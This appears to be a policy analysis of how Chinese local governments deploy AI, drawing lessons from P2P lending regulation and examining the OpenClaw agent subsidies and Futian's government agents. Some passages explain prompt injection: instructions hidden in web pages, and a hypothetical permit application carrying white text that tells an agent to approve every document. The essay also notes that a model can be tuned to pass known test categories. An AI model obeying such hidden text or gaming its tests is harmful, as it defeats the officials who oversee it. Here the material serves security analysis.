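A factory's chimney is at a known address, and anyone with the right instrument can measure its emissions. Some AI duties are almost as easy to check, but when an office skips others, the only evidence is inside that office.

| AI duty | What an outsider can check | Closest pollution case | Likely *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers from a public chatbot | Its answers, from any phone | Automatic air monitor | High |
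| Labels on AI images and video | The label and the file's hidden marker | Monitor that detects only some pollutants | Medium |
| No servers left open to the internet | Whether the server answers a stranger's connection | Satellite | High if someone scans |
| Security test before an internal launch | A report that the office supplies | City's own manual readings | Low |
| Test of a diagnostic model on a clinic's patients | Almost nothing without the clinic's records | Pollutant with no monitor | Very low |
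| Real human review of AI decisions | Staff at work, or logs that the office keeps | Scrubber that runs only during inspections | Very low |

Content tests are the closest equivalent of an air monitor, but they have the same weakness as a water station. A company that knows the standard question categories can tune its model to them and neglect everything else. Inspectors would learn more by asking new questions through an ordinary user's account.

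Exposed servers are the best enforcement opportunity that Beijing may not be fully using. Software can quickly scan every internet address in a province without notice or the mayor's cooperation. It would find a chatbot's database that the bureau had left open to the public, but it takes a tester with an account to find one that blocks strangers yet lets any logged-in patient read other patients' records.

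Human review is much harder to check. Suppose a model recommends decisions on 300 applications for housing aid and an official has to approve each one. The work takes 15 hours if the official spends three minutes on each application, but only 20 minutes if the official clicks "approve" every four seconds. The decisions may look identical afterwards. Time stamps in the system's log would show the difference, and under the October 2025 guidelines for government models, departments should keep logs that auditors can check. But the departments hold these logs themselves, much as cities once held their own air readings.

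A scrubber costs money to run every day, so a plant can save money by turning it off as soon as the inspectors leave. A security test, by contrast, is mostly a one-time expense. If an inspection forces a health bureau to test its chatbot and fix a vulnerability, the fix lasts after the inspectors go, at least until somebody updates the software. Inspection campaigns may therefore have longer effects on security testing than they had on sulphur dioxide. Human review is more like the scrubber, because it takes staff time every day and can stop the day after an inspection.

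Regulators check some AI systems after launch. Local cyberspace offices patrol public services, and the medical device regulator samples approved products from the market each year, which could in principle include diagnostic software. Neither practice covers a general model that a hospital has adapted for its own use. No central regulator appears to routinely test randomly chosen AI systems inside government offices or clinics.

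Such a programme wouldn't need to be large. Suppose a city's government uses 500 AI systems and a provincial team tests 25 of them each year, chosen at random and without notice. Each system then has a 5% chance of being tested in any year and almost a 10% chance over two years, well above the 4% threshold for a penalty of two lost years. If the penalty is only a reprimand, the team would have to test about 48 systems a year to pass the 18% threshold over two years. Either way, the team has to report what it finds, and the city can't be one of its customers.

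## Does correction come before the harm? Evidence from Internet Plus

Without random checks of this kind, Beijing often learns that a local system is unsafe only when it fails in public. How much harm the system does before it is corrected depends on how quickly Beijing reacts. The closest precedent is Internet Plus, the State Council's 2015 initiative to spread the internet through the economy. Its worst failure was online lending, which Beijing encouraged, then regulated, and closed down in November 2020. In August 2020, savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion), according to the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin (2020).

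### One plan, many copies

Premier Li Keqiang called for an Internet Plus plan in March 2015. An NDRC official told a State Council briefing on 26 June that ten departments led by the NDRC had drafted the plan and that the State Council had approved it two days earlier. The final text, the State Council's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015), covered eleven fields, including farming, energy, transport and AI, and set goals for 2018 and 2025.

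Like the AI Plus opinion, the Internet Plus opinion created no offences, made the NDRC the coordinator, and told local governments to suit their plans to local conditions and stop "blind construction". But it set no target adoption rate like AI Plus's 70%, so officials were probably under less pressure to launch quickly.

In finance, the State Council wanted online services to "develop rapidly". It also told regulators to standardise online lending, protect investors and prevent risks from spreading. It made seven agencies responsible for this task, with the central bank in the lead, whereas the safety passage in AI Plus names no responsible agency.

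Shenzhen issued its own Internet Plus plan on 12 August 2015, six weeks after the national one. The city promised to promote the "standardised development" of lending platforms. Its finance office took charge, with support from the local branches of the central bank and the three national financial regulators. Shenzhen also offered equity investment and interest subsidies for Internet Plus projects, told every district to write its own plan, and wanted both quick and lasting results. It promised to minimise checks before companies entered the market and to supervise them afterwards.

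Ministries also made their own versions. The industry ministry's action plan for 2015–2018, which the north-eastern city of Panjin posted on its website, focused on manufacturing and small companies. Online lending is the clearest example of how this kind of promotion could go wrong, and an industry website recorded when platforms opened and failed.

### How online lending grew

In peer-to-peer (P2P) lending, a website matches savers with people or small firms that want to borrow. A pure P2P platform only introduces the two sides and collects a fee, so the saver bears the loss if the borrower doesn't repay. China's first platforms opened in 2006 and 2007. State banks paid savers very little and lent mostly to state companies and other large firms, so the platforms easily found both savers and borrowers.

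Few Chinese platforms kept to the pure form. For *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?*, Chen, Deakin and colleagues (2021) interviewed executives, lawyers, judges and officials in 2017 and 2018. One executive described a well-known platform that charged borrowers 30% a year, paid savers 10% and used the difference to cover bad loans. Many platforms guaranteed that savers would get their money back. These platforms did a bank's work without a bank's licence or minimum capital. HKUST IEMS, a research institute in Hong Kong, partly blames competition, because platforms with many rivals had more reason to offer guarantees.

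Officials helped make peer-to-peer lending look safe. State-owned companies founded many of the platforms, according to TechNode (2019). Caixin's *How P2P Turned Into an ATM for Cash-Strapped Companies* (2018) reports that platforms often had the implicit backing of local governments. The Caixin commentary *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn’t Be Possible* (2018) explains that savers also took Internet Plus itself as an endorsement and expected the government to rescue them. Patients might similarly trust an untested hospital chatbot more because it belongs to a national initiative.

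Internet Plus can't have started the boom, because platforms had already lent about 253 billion yuan in 2014. But Chen, Deakin and colleagues argue that it gave regulators a reason not to intervene. Before 2016, platforms faced few rules written specifically for them, but the law already banned unlicensed deposit-taking and fundraising fraud. Caixin's editors later argued that many platforms' violations had been well known between 2012 and 2015. New rules would have helped, but regulators also weren't enforcing the existing ones.

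### Ezubao and the first rules

Ezubao opened in July 2014 and promised savers between 9% and 14.6% a year, according to Fortune (2016). It was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from new ones. Its chairman later admitted that the company had invented the projects it raised money for. When Ezubao collapsed in December 2015, thousands of investors protested. Beijing's courts later found that it had taken 59.8 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people and failed to repay 38 billion, according to Asia Times. The average loss was roughly 42,000 yuan (about $6,400) per investor.

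All this took only 17 months, so a local leader who took office when Ezubao opened would probably still have been in post when it failed. Short postings don't explain this case well. A better explanation is that most victims lived elsewhere. Guo Feng (2017), in *Regulation of P2P Lending*, pointed out that local governments did most of the supervision, although platforms could easily do business across regions. A city could gain taxes and jobs from a platform while other cities bore many of the losses.

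The central government reacted fairly quickly. In April 2016 it began a clean-up of online finance, and in August, eight months after Ezubao collapsed, the banking regulator led the release of interim measures for lending platforms. Platforms could no longer take deposits or guarantee repayment. One person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan from a single platform and 1 million yuan across all of them. Every platform, old or new, had to register with its local financial office, which gave those offices a clear supervisory role.

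This fits the claim that a scandal leads to a campaign or a binding rule within a year. But platform lending grew by more than a third in the year after the rules appeared, from about 2.06 trillion yuan in 2016 to 2.8 trillion in 2017.

### Supervisors without staff

Part of the reason is that local offices lacked the staff to do the job. In 2016 Shanghai's finance bureau had between 16 and 39 staff, compared with about 300 at the national banking regulator's Shanghai branch, according to a 2019 Reuters report carried by Asian Legal Business. The city bureaus passed the work down to districts, some of which had nobody to do it, and the districts relied on data from the platforms themselves. Hebei's largest platform said that the finance bureau had not answered 200 of its reports and requests. The central regulator also had only a few full-time staff drafting rules for thousands of platforms,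 according to China Banking News' *Is China's P2P Crisis the Result of Regulatory Negligence?*.

Registration was also nearly impossible, and the requirements kept changing. A lawyer told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that platforms in Shenzhen apparently needed approval from seven departments and had to keep customers' money at a bank with a branch in the city. Small banks didn't qualify, and large ones weren't interested or charged about ten times as much. Platforms were supposed to register by June 2018, according to The Finanser (2018), a finance blog. In July the authorities extended the clean-up for another two years.

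Still, even weak supervision seems to have made a difference. *Monitoring Fintech Firms* (Chen, Hu and Zhang, 2023) finds that a 10% longer drive from a platform to its local regulator's office raised the platform's likelihood of collapse by about 10%. Distance also made fraudulent collapses more likely and orderly exits less likely. Dishonest founders might choose remote offices, so the paper also examines changes that platforms didn't choose. When Hangzhou's government moved its offices in October 2016, platforms that ended up farther away failed more often. When a subway station opened near a platform, its risk of failure fell.

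The Hangzhou result is open to doubt because the comparison was with platforms in other cities and the move came only weeks after the new national rules. But the different tests give consistent results. The effect of distance also weakened after August 2016, when the rules made clear who was responsible. In the inequality, *p* rises when an inspector can visit easily and knows that the job is his. With a county cyberspace office that has three employees and no clear duty to test hospital software, *p* would stay low.

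### Who gained from waiting

Apart from staff shortages, some officials had reasons to leave platforms open. The researcher Martin Chorzempa described "symbiotic relationships" between local governments and platforms that lent to public projects. One lender backed by a local government told him that it funded projects banks wouldn't. Huang and Wang (2021), in *The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China*, concluded that local regulators had failed to balance economic growth against investor protection.

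Closing a bad platform also exposes its losses. Suppose a platform takes in 100 million yuan, promises 10% a year and loses 20 million on bad loans. After a year it owes 110 million and has 80 million, a gap of 30 million. If savers leave their money in and the remaining funds earn nothing, the gap grows to 41 million after two years and about 53 million after three.

Suppose a district leader discovers the gap after the first year and expects to change posts two years later. If he closes the platform at once, he takes the blame for a loss of 30 million yuan. If he waits and the platform has a 50% chance of failing before he leaves, the expected loss while he is in office is at most about 27 million. He gains by waiting, although savers may lose another 23 million.

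Central regulators had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to the 2018 commentary in Caixin, they knew that strict enforcement would cause many platforms to fail at once. The failures would bring angry savers onto the streets, which officials especially want to avoid before a major political meeting. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, a Bank of Finland paper, found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with the money before major political events, and that bankruptcies and disappearances became more likely afterwards. The pattern was stronger for platforms with political connections. This doesn't prove that officials delayed failures, since owners may have feared tougher policing at such times, but it suggests that politics affected when the public learned about losses. Officials may have similar reasons to keep quiet about a failed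 AI system before the 2027 Party congress.

### From 2018 to zero

Savers lost confidence in the summer of 2018, as the economy slowed and officials said the state would no longer stand behind risky investments. Platforms then had about 50 million registered users and 1.3 trillion yuan in outstanding loans, according to BNN Bloomberg. Customers tried to sell their loans at a discount or went to the platforms' offices to demand their money. One platform, Qian88.com, blamed investor panic when it closed, and police had to keep order at its office. Between June and August, 243 platforms failed, and protests followed.

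On 12 August the financial regulators announced ten measures, which banned new platforms and required local governments to open channels for complaints, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. Regulators also asked the state companies that handle bad bank debts to help.

A draft of a new registration system leaked in April 2019. It would have required national platforms to have at least 500 million yuan in capital, but the authorities never published it. By the end of the year Hunan, Shandong, Henan and Chongqing had banned the whole business. These places had few platforms, so a shutdown did them little harm. A senior official at the national regulator said the main goal was now to wind the industry down.

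Counts of platforms vary. Chen, Hu and Zhang put the peak at 3,798, in the last quarter of 2015. The banking regulator later gave a figure of about 5,000, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020), and Reuters gave 6,000. The table combines Chen, Hu and Zhang's figures with counts of closures from The China Project's *The P2P boom is truly over* (2019). Its count of survivors in 2018 comes from BOFIT (2018), a research institute at Finland's central bank, and its count of the last survivors comes from China Banking News (2020).

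| Year | Platforms | New loans (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Fewer than 30 | 0.1 |
| 2014 | No count | 253 |
| 2015 | 3,798 operating at the end of the year | No figure |
| 2016 | 1,717 collapsed during the year | 2,063 |
| 2017 | 1,407 closed in the 12 months to June 2018 | 2,805 |
| 2018 | Just over 1,800 operating in August | Just under 1,800 |
| 2019 | 708 operating in August | 965 |
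| 2020 | 29 in June, 15 in August, 3 in early November, none by mid-November | No figure |

The 2019 figures are uncertain because Chen, Hu and Zhang give a different count, 1,602 platforms still operating in October. Both counts came from the same industry website, so the difference is probably in how "operating" was defined.

By February 2021 police had recovered more than 80 billion yuan in assets, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). That was about a tenth of what savers were owed in August 2020. The losses fell mostly on households. They were modest for the financial system because P2P loans were only about 1% of bank loans in June 2018, according to BIS's *P2P lending in China*.

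Some platforms were honest, and researchers disagree about whether closing them all was necessary. Huang and Wang blame the industry's end on regulatory failure more than on bad business, and criticise Beijing for reacting late and then too harshly. Chen, Deakin and colleagues think regulators had little choice by then, because separating honest platforms from fraudulent ones would have taken too long and carried too much political risk. These views are compatible, because the regulator could have inspected the platforms one by one in 2012, but by 2018 there were too many and savers were already panicking.

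### Taxis and doctors

Other parts of Internet Plus, such as online taxi booking, did less damage than online lending. The State Council's 2015 opinions used the same phrase for both, 规范发展 ("develop in a standardised way"), so the wording can't explain why the results differed.

In July 2016, weeks before the lending rules, the transport ministry and six other bodies issued binding measures on ride-hailing. Platforms, cars and drivers all needed licences. Drivers needed three years' experience and no record of violent crime. Platforms, as the carriers, were liable for passengers' safety.

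Many ride-hailing drivers worked for years without the required licences. But some cities were stricter than the central government asked. Beijing and Shanghai, for example, allowed only registered local residents to drive. Cities had reasons to be strict, because taxi drivers had gone on strike over the competition and ride-hailing cars added to traffic. Local officials also gained much less from ignoring violations by ride-hailing platforms than from ignoring violations by platforms that lent money to public projects.

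The worst harm came from a service that the measures didn't cover. The ministries had left carpooling, in which private drivers share trips they are already making, to city governments. In May and August 2018, drivers murdered two young women who had booked rides through the carpooling service of Didi, the largest ride-hailing company. Didi suspended the service after the second murder, and central ministries sent inspectors to ride-hailing companies. The generative AI measures have a similar gap, since they leave out tools that an office uses only internally.

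Online medicine is a closer parallel to the hospital chatbot. The State Council wanted hospitals and companies to explore online prescriptions, and China's first internet hospital opened in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, in December 2015. In July 2018 the national health authorities issued trial rules that allowed doctors to treat returning patients online for common and chronic illnesses, but not to make a first diagnosis. In 2022 they banned using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

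These rules came without a collapse on the scale of online lending. Medicine already had licensed hospitals and named doctors, so an online service had to fit into a system where someone was responsible for each patient. A hospital chatbot that advises patients can fit into the same system, but an AI agent that a county office installs to sort applications has no licensed professional responsible for its work.

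### Losses that nobody can see

Savers who lost money on a P2P platform knew who had failed them, how much they had lost and when the payments stopped. They could find each other and protest, and protests worried Beijing more than the losses did. "Top regulators don't necessarily see the bigger picture," a banking regulator told Reuters, adding that mass protests would probably lead the authorities to cut off the whole industry.

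A leak of patients' records would be almost as visible, but a model's mistakes in ranking families for housing aid would not. If the model makes the same mistake in 200 cases, the 200 disappointed families don't know that it happened to the others too. Without a protest, there may be no campaign or new rule.

AI is also easier to correct than online lending in some ways. A city can switch off a faulty chatbot without wiping out anyone's savings, so its leaders have less reason to delay. An error in one office doesn't make people across the country rush to withdraw their money. China also already requires companies to file public chatbots before launch, whereas it made licences compulsory for every financial business only after the losses.

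These three parts of Internet Plus allow a rough estimate of the delay for AI that lacks such rules. P2P lending grew about sixtyfold between 2013 and 2017 (Ding, Kavuri and Milne, 2021, *Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending*), and binding central rules arrived more than three years into that boom. The rules for ride-hailing came about two years after the apps began offering rides in private cars in 2014, and those for online medicine came about two and a half years after the Wuzhen hospital opened.

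If the gap for government AI is also two to four years, counting from early 2025, when local offices began installing large models in great numbers, binding rules for internal systems would arrive between early 2027 and early 2029. Three cases are too few for a firm forecast. But the 2027 adoption target falls near the start of that range, so many offices would have installed their systems before the rules arrived.

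A new rule would also take time to work. Online lending volume peaked the year after the central rules came out, and it took more than four years from their release for the last platforms to close. If Beijing made security tests compulsory for government AI in 2027, local offices would have to check thousands of systems already in use with their existing staff.

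## What local governments did with DeepSeek and OpenClaw

Binding rules for the AI that officials install in their own offices may be years away, but two waves of adoption give some idea of how officials behave without them. In early 2025 local governments rushed to install language models from DeepSeek. In March 2026 several districts offered subsidies for OpenClaw, a free AI agent, in the same week that central bodies warned about it.

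### The DeepSeek rush

Local governments raced to use DeepSeek to draft documents, analyse data, answer the public's questions and draw up policies, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. The models were free to download, so an office could run one on government servers without sending files to the company. A national count of these deployments would mean little, because a city could announce one after connecting the model to a single office's document software.

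The clearest record of safety checks comes from the leading hospitals covered earlier, which reported pre-launch assessments for only 21 of 58 DeepSeek models. The central guidelines on government use of large models came out in October 2025, months after the rush to adopt DeepSeek began, so the first offices to install it had only general security and secrecy law to follow.

An unnamed official who works for a city in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that her government had "frantically" promoted DeepSeek. A year later, she said, talk of DeepSeek had died down and her colleagues mostly used Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, because it suited their daily work better.

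The switch to Doubao is evidence that the rush was not pure formalism, since people who never use a tool don't look for a better one. But it also creates a safety problem, because tests of the DeepSeek system don't cover Doubao, a different model from a different company. If staff use Doubao's public app, their documents also leave the government's servers.

The same official thought many cities kept doing this to follow a trend. She said her province had little AI industry, so its only realistic option was to add more uses of AI. She also said a city had to keep talking about AI, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was about to issue policies on OpenClaw too.

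She is one person in one city, but her account supports the inequality's assumption that officials expect blame for being slow. It also suggests that this pressure may lead to riskier choices in poorer places. Shenzhen can compete by attracting AI companies, while a city without any has to compete by installing AI in its own offices, probably with fewer people who can test it.

### What OpenClaw does

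The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a framework that runs on the user's computer and relies on whichever language model the user chooses. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, connects to email, calendars and other software, and remembers what it has done, as Gordon (2026) explains in *'Raise a lobster'*. Chinese users call running it "raising a lobster" because its logo is a red lobster. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed. Engineers charged 500 yuan to install it at a customer's home or office, and also charged to remove it.

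A mistake by an AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot's bad answer, because the agent can delete files or send them to strangers. A Shanghai university's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, describes the main dangers. Older versions accepted connections from any address on the network instead of only from the computer they ran on, and monitoring had found more than 340,000 copies worldwide exposed to the internet. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page, which the agent reads and follows. Some add-ons steal passwords. The agent may also misinterpret a request and delete important data.

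Beijing could find a county's exposed agents with the kind of internet scan described earlier, but a scan wouldn't reveal an unexposed agent with too much access to an office's files.

### A week of subsidies

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, acted first. On 7 March 2026 it published ten draft measures, which local media nicknamed the "Lobster 10", and invited comments until 6 April. The next day it began recruiting 100 people to test a storage device with OpenClaw preinstalled, according to Baptista in *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies, despite Beijing's security concerns*. Wuxi's high-tech zone followed on 9 March and Hefei's on 10 March. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts with draft packages within about a week, including Changshu, Hangzhou's Xiaoshan and Nanjing's Qixia, and found their methods nearly identical.

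| Place | Measures | Largest support for one recipient | Public data or services on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 10 | 10 million yuan, as equity investment | Anonymised data on transport, health care and city management |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 12 | 5 million yuan | None reported |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 15 | 10 million yuan | Health care, manufacturing and smart-city services for testing agents |
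| Changshu | 13 | 6 million yuan | Anonymised government datasets |

The figures for Hefei and Changshu come from Jiemian News' *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*, and the Wuxi figures come from Zhang's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*.

Longgang moved quickly on OpenClaw, a popular tool that helped it meet a target it already had. Its draft cites AI Plus and a Shenzhen plan for "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a team. The city plan, in force since January, calls for more than ten communities for such companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026).

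Cheng thinks these districts now compete less over how many firms they attract and more over how many agents run on their territory and how much computing those agents use. Paying for use is better than paying for announcements or counting accounts, but it rewards secure and insecure agents alike, since both use computing power.

### Who warned whom

Central bodies and state media had raised concerns about OpenClaw for about a month before Longgang's draft. The most important warning came on 10 March, when the national cyber emergency centre called the software's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026). TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) lists the risks the centre identified, including stolen credentials, deleted data and malicious plug-ins. An industry ministry database of software vulnerabilities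 published guidance the next day. The central bank also warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

None of these warnings banned anything. The reported restrictions came in separate notices that Beijing has not published. Bloomberg first reported them on 11 March in a story carried by The Star as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices banned certain employees from installing it, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

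Reuters reported the same variation on the same day. One source said regulators had ordered staff at state companies not to deploy OpenClaw. A second, at a government agency, said the agency had advised staff against installing it but had not banned it.

| Date in March 2026 | Who issued it | Who it was for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | National cyber emergency centre | Users in general | Advice |
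| 11 | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Users in general | Advice |
| Reported on 11 | Regulators, by one account | Staff of some agencies, state companies and banks | Ban, prior approval or advice, depending on the notice |
| 22 | The emergency centre and an industry association | Users, companies, cloud providers and developers | Recommendations |

Beijing appears to have restricted the use of OpenClaw by people who work for the state, with rules that differ by workplace, and to have advised everyone else to be careful. The claim that China bans OpenClaw is therefore too strong.

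The central government was not uniformly cautious either. The state-backed National Supercomputing Internet Platform offered each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens (the units of text a model processes) for two weeks, according to *China's OpenClaw boom*. A mayor who saw that offer could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted people to use the software.

### Did any district break an order?

On the public evidence, the local subsidies for OpenClaw did not violate the notices restricting its use. The subsidies went mainly to private companies and their founders, while the notices restricted staff at state bodies. Longgang also published its draft four days before the restrictions became public. The reported notices do not forbid districts from paying private companies that build on OpenClaw, and Reuters could not establish whether they would affect local subsidies.

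The separation is less clear in the details. Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* offers awards of up to 1 million yuan for outstanding OpenClaw projects in several fields, including "smart government" and "smart health care". A private company could win one for an agent that works inside a public hospital. In early March, a research centre of Shenzhen's health commission ran an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people as part of AI Plus. The notices were meant to restrain staff like those who run the city's clinics.

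On 14 March, after the warnings, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with the start-up Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed the software for visitors for free. Two days later Guangdong's planning commission issued a three-year plan to support AI one-person companies, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). The plan backs the companies rather than OpenClaw in particular. Neither the district nor the province broke a published rule, but the district did not treat the emergency centre's alert as a reason to stop.

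### What the drafts left out

Longgang's draft doesn't require a subsidised company to test its agent, limit the agent's access to files or report an attack. Its only safeguard is that public data must be anonymised before the district opens it up. Wuxi's 12 measures do cover compliance in some form, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

Longgang does attach a safety condition to a subsidy in its general AI measures, under which a company can receive up to 500,000 yuan for a model only if the model has completed the national filing procedure. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar rule in Guangzhou's Haizhu district, where only companies that have registered a model or algorithm can claim back part of their spending on running or training models. Longhua pays up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm that enters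 a CAC filing list, according to a July 2026 round-up on China.com.

These districts all relied on a check that the CAC already runs, so they did not have to design their own. No such check existed for an open-source agent running on a company's own computers. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Jiemian News that platforms offering AI assistants should assess the security risks, but no central body issued a certificate for such assessments that districts could ask for.

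A district could still have paid only for installations that passed a security scan afterwards. Wuxi offered cloud platforms up to 1 million yuan for installing OpenClaw free of charge, and the emergency centre's main complaint was about default settings, which the installer can change. If a platform installed 2,000 agents and spent an extra 15 minutes securing each one, the added work would take 500 hours, or about three months for one engineer.

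### After the comment deadline

The draft was to take effect on an unspecified day in 2026 and remain in force for three years. No final version appears to have followed the 6 April deadline. The July round-up of Shenzhen's support for data companies lists only Longgang's general AI measures, although the OpenClaw draft also offered to pay half of a company's bill for data services. An October Xinhua article on Longgang's use of new technology in public projects repeatedly mentioned AI and Huawei's HarmonyOS but did not mention OpenClaw.

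This suggests that Longgang dropped or delayed the measures, but doesn't show why. The central warnings may have been the reason, or the craze may have passed, as the DeepSeek craze had. The district may also have moved the support into its general programme. In its replies to comments on the general measures, it accepted a request to support open-source projects for models and agents. Other districts may have finished their own drafts.

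Some policies elsewhere refer to agents in general. In June, Dongcheng District government in central Beijing published a draft, *东城区关于支持OPC高质量发展的若干措施*, that offered to cover half of a one-person company's computing or model costs for work with AI tools, including agents. Bao'an District government (2026) encouraged companies to combine agents and "domestic AI software" with their devices. A district can keep subsidising OpenClaw under the term "agents" without attracting attention, so the change of wording is weak evidence of a change in practice. In Shenzhen's Qianhai zone, Qianhai Authority's undated *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* still names the product, promising one-person companies a platform with OpenClaw deployment built in.

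### Do Chinese versions solve the problem?

The Chinese companies Tencent, Huawei, Moonshot and Zhipu responded by releasing their own versions of OpenClaw in the week before Nikkei Asia's mid-March article. These versions use Chinese-made language models, so data stays on the user's machine or on servers in China. Nikkei Asia thought this should settle many of Beijing's concerns about data security.

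Using a Chinese model settles the concern that Chinese data might go abroad, but it does much less about the dangers in the emergency centre's alert. Whichever country its model comes from, an agent with access to every file on a computer can delete them all, and hidden instructions in a web page can mislead it.

Later products for companies dealt with those dangers more directly. Baidu launched DuMate on 22 March, the day the emergency centre issued its recommendations, and advertised permission controls and a sandbox (a closed area that limits what the agent can touch). Tencent's ClawPro followed on 2 April with what the company called four layers of security protection, according to DoNews. Both descriptions come from the sellers. The warnings probably helped these companies sell security, which is one way advice can affect behaviour without penalties.

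### Futian's digital employees

Of these cases, Futian's comes closest to conflicting with the notices. The district launched its first "AI digital employees" on DeepSeek in 2025, and on the weekend of 7 and 8 March 2026 it released a second version built on DinTal Claw, a localised form of OpenClaw. Staff call the new version "Government Lobster". Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist at the company that developed it, told China Daily that as far as he knew its agents were among the first OpenClaw agents in Chinese government.

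When a business applies to change its health permit, the agent system downloads seven types of document, reviews them and gives staff an opinion within minutes. This step used to take up to a working day. The system also sorts residents' complaints and suggests improvements.

Futian could argue that the notices didn't apply because they mostly concerned staff who installed OpenClaw on office devices. The district had instead commissioned a modified version and ran it on the government's external network, which carries unclassified work. It is not publicly known whether Futian received a notice or asked anyone for approval.

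Security researchers worry most about agents that can read private data, communicate with the outside and take in content from strangers. Futian's agent handles residents' records and reads documents that applicants upload. An applicant could hide an instruction in a permit application, for example in white text on a white page, telling the agent to mark every document as valid. Firewalls don't stop this, because the applicant submits the document through the proper channel.

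Futian has more safeguards than most accounts of the OpenClaw craze suggest. It issued rules for its government robots in September 2024, before the DeepSeek and OpenClaw waves and a year before the central guidelines. *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线* (宋, 林 and 党, 2026) reported in June 2026 that 43 kinds of digital employee were in use. Each has a permanent member of staff as its "guardian", who checks its output and is responsible for it. A list sets out what the agents may not do. At key steps, such as the preliminary review of health permits, the system can block an action and record it.

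The district also responded to residents' concerns. When one asked what would happen if a robot got out of control, Futian's human resources bureau replied that the rules confined robots to preset tasks and provided for an emergency stop or a switch to a safe mode. Another feared that services would get worse, and the bureau said it would regularly review whether to keep each robot in use. These rules are sensible, and no binding central order required Futian to write them for its own staff tools. They count against the claim that local governments ignore safety whenever Beijing's requirements are vague.

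It is harder to know how well the rules work. The June article gives no error rate, no security test results and no example of a robot that failed its review. The district does publish many figures on speed. A first draft of meeting minutes takes ten minutes instead of two hours, and a proposed decision on a document takes 30 seconds instead of five minutes. Analysing complaints takes a day instead of about two weeks, though China Daily had put the old time at up to a month. Residents' satisfaction with complaint handling rose from 48% to about 70%, and AI may have contributed.

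The guardian system also gives the credit and the blame to different people. A district leader gets credit for launching an agent (*G* in the inequality), while the guardian, probably a clerk, answers for its mistakes (*L*). The guardian has strong reason to be careful but little power to delay a launch. If the agent summarizes two weeks of complaints in a day, the guardian can't reread them all and can only judge whether the report looks plausible.

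The notices didn't hold Futian back for long. In April, at a conference on AI applications, the province presented the district's work as a model case. The June article stressed that the whole system, including its chips, was domestic and under Chinese control, and it didn't mention OpenClaw.

### How Longgang rewards its officials

The earlier estimate of *G* relied on invented figures for what a launch adds to an official's career. Longgang has published more concrete information. Since 2024 it has required public investment projects, such as schools and care homes, to look for ways to use new technology. By October 2026 it had completed 381 projects worth 21.7 billion yuan under this reform, and 131 of them involved AI.

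According to Xinhua, the district treats officials' innovation results as an important factor in appointments. It has also issued a list of errors for which it won't hold them responsible. The district's science bureau wrote the list with the Party's discipline commission and the audit bureau, the two bodies officials would otherwise fear. Eleven types of simple project need no evaluation.

So the reform raises *G* and lowers *L*. In the middle row of the earlier Chongqing estimate, skipping a test was worthwhile if the chance of being caught was below about 4%. If Longgang's credit for innovation doubled the gain and its error list halved the penalty, that threshold would rise to about 16%. The sizes of both changes are guesses, but their direction is clear. Xinhua doesn't print the error list, which may well exclude security failures.

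The district evaluates most of these projects. Its experts review the technology, the lifetime costs and the results afterwards, and it writes technical requirements into its tenders. Xinhua doesn't mention a security test. One completed project is a 350-bed care home where AI monitors residents and raises an alarm within ten seconds of a fall, and a missed fall there would do more harm than an error in a memo.

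The reform also helped the rest of the country. A Longgang school tested ceiling microphones that use AI to pick up a teacher's voice, and a technical standard led by the education ministry drew on the results. More than 200 schools in Shenzhen now use the product. Local experiments are supposed to work this way, with a small trial and measurements leading to a central standard.

On 20 October 2026 the NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus and warned against blind expansion, named the reform a national model case. The reform rewards officials for new technology and excuses some of their mistakes. Beijing has endorsed this approach, so Longgang's eagerness can hardly count as defiance.

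### Leaks, penalties and withdrawals

The emergency centre said in March that improper installation and use of OpenClaw had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*). Published accounts of the alert don't link any of these problems to a government office. The mishaps reporters described involved private users, such as one whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages.

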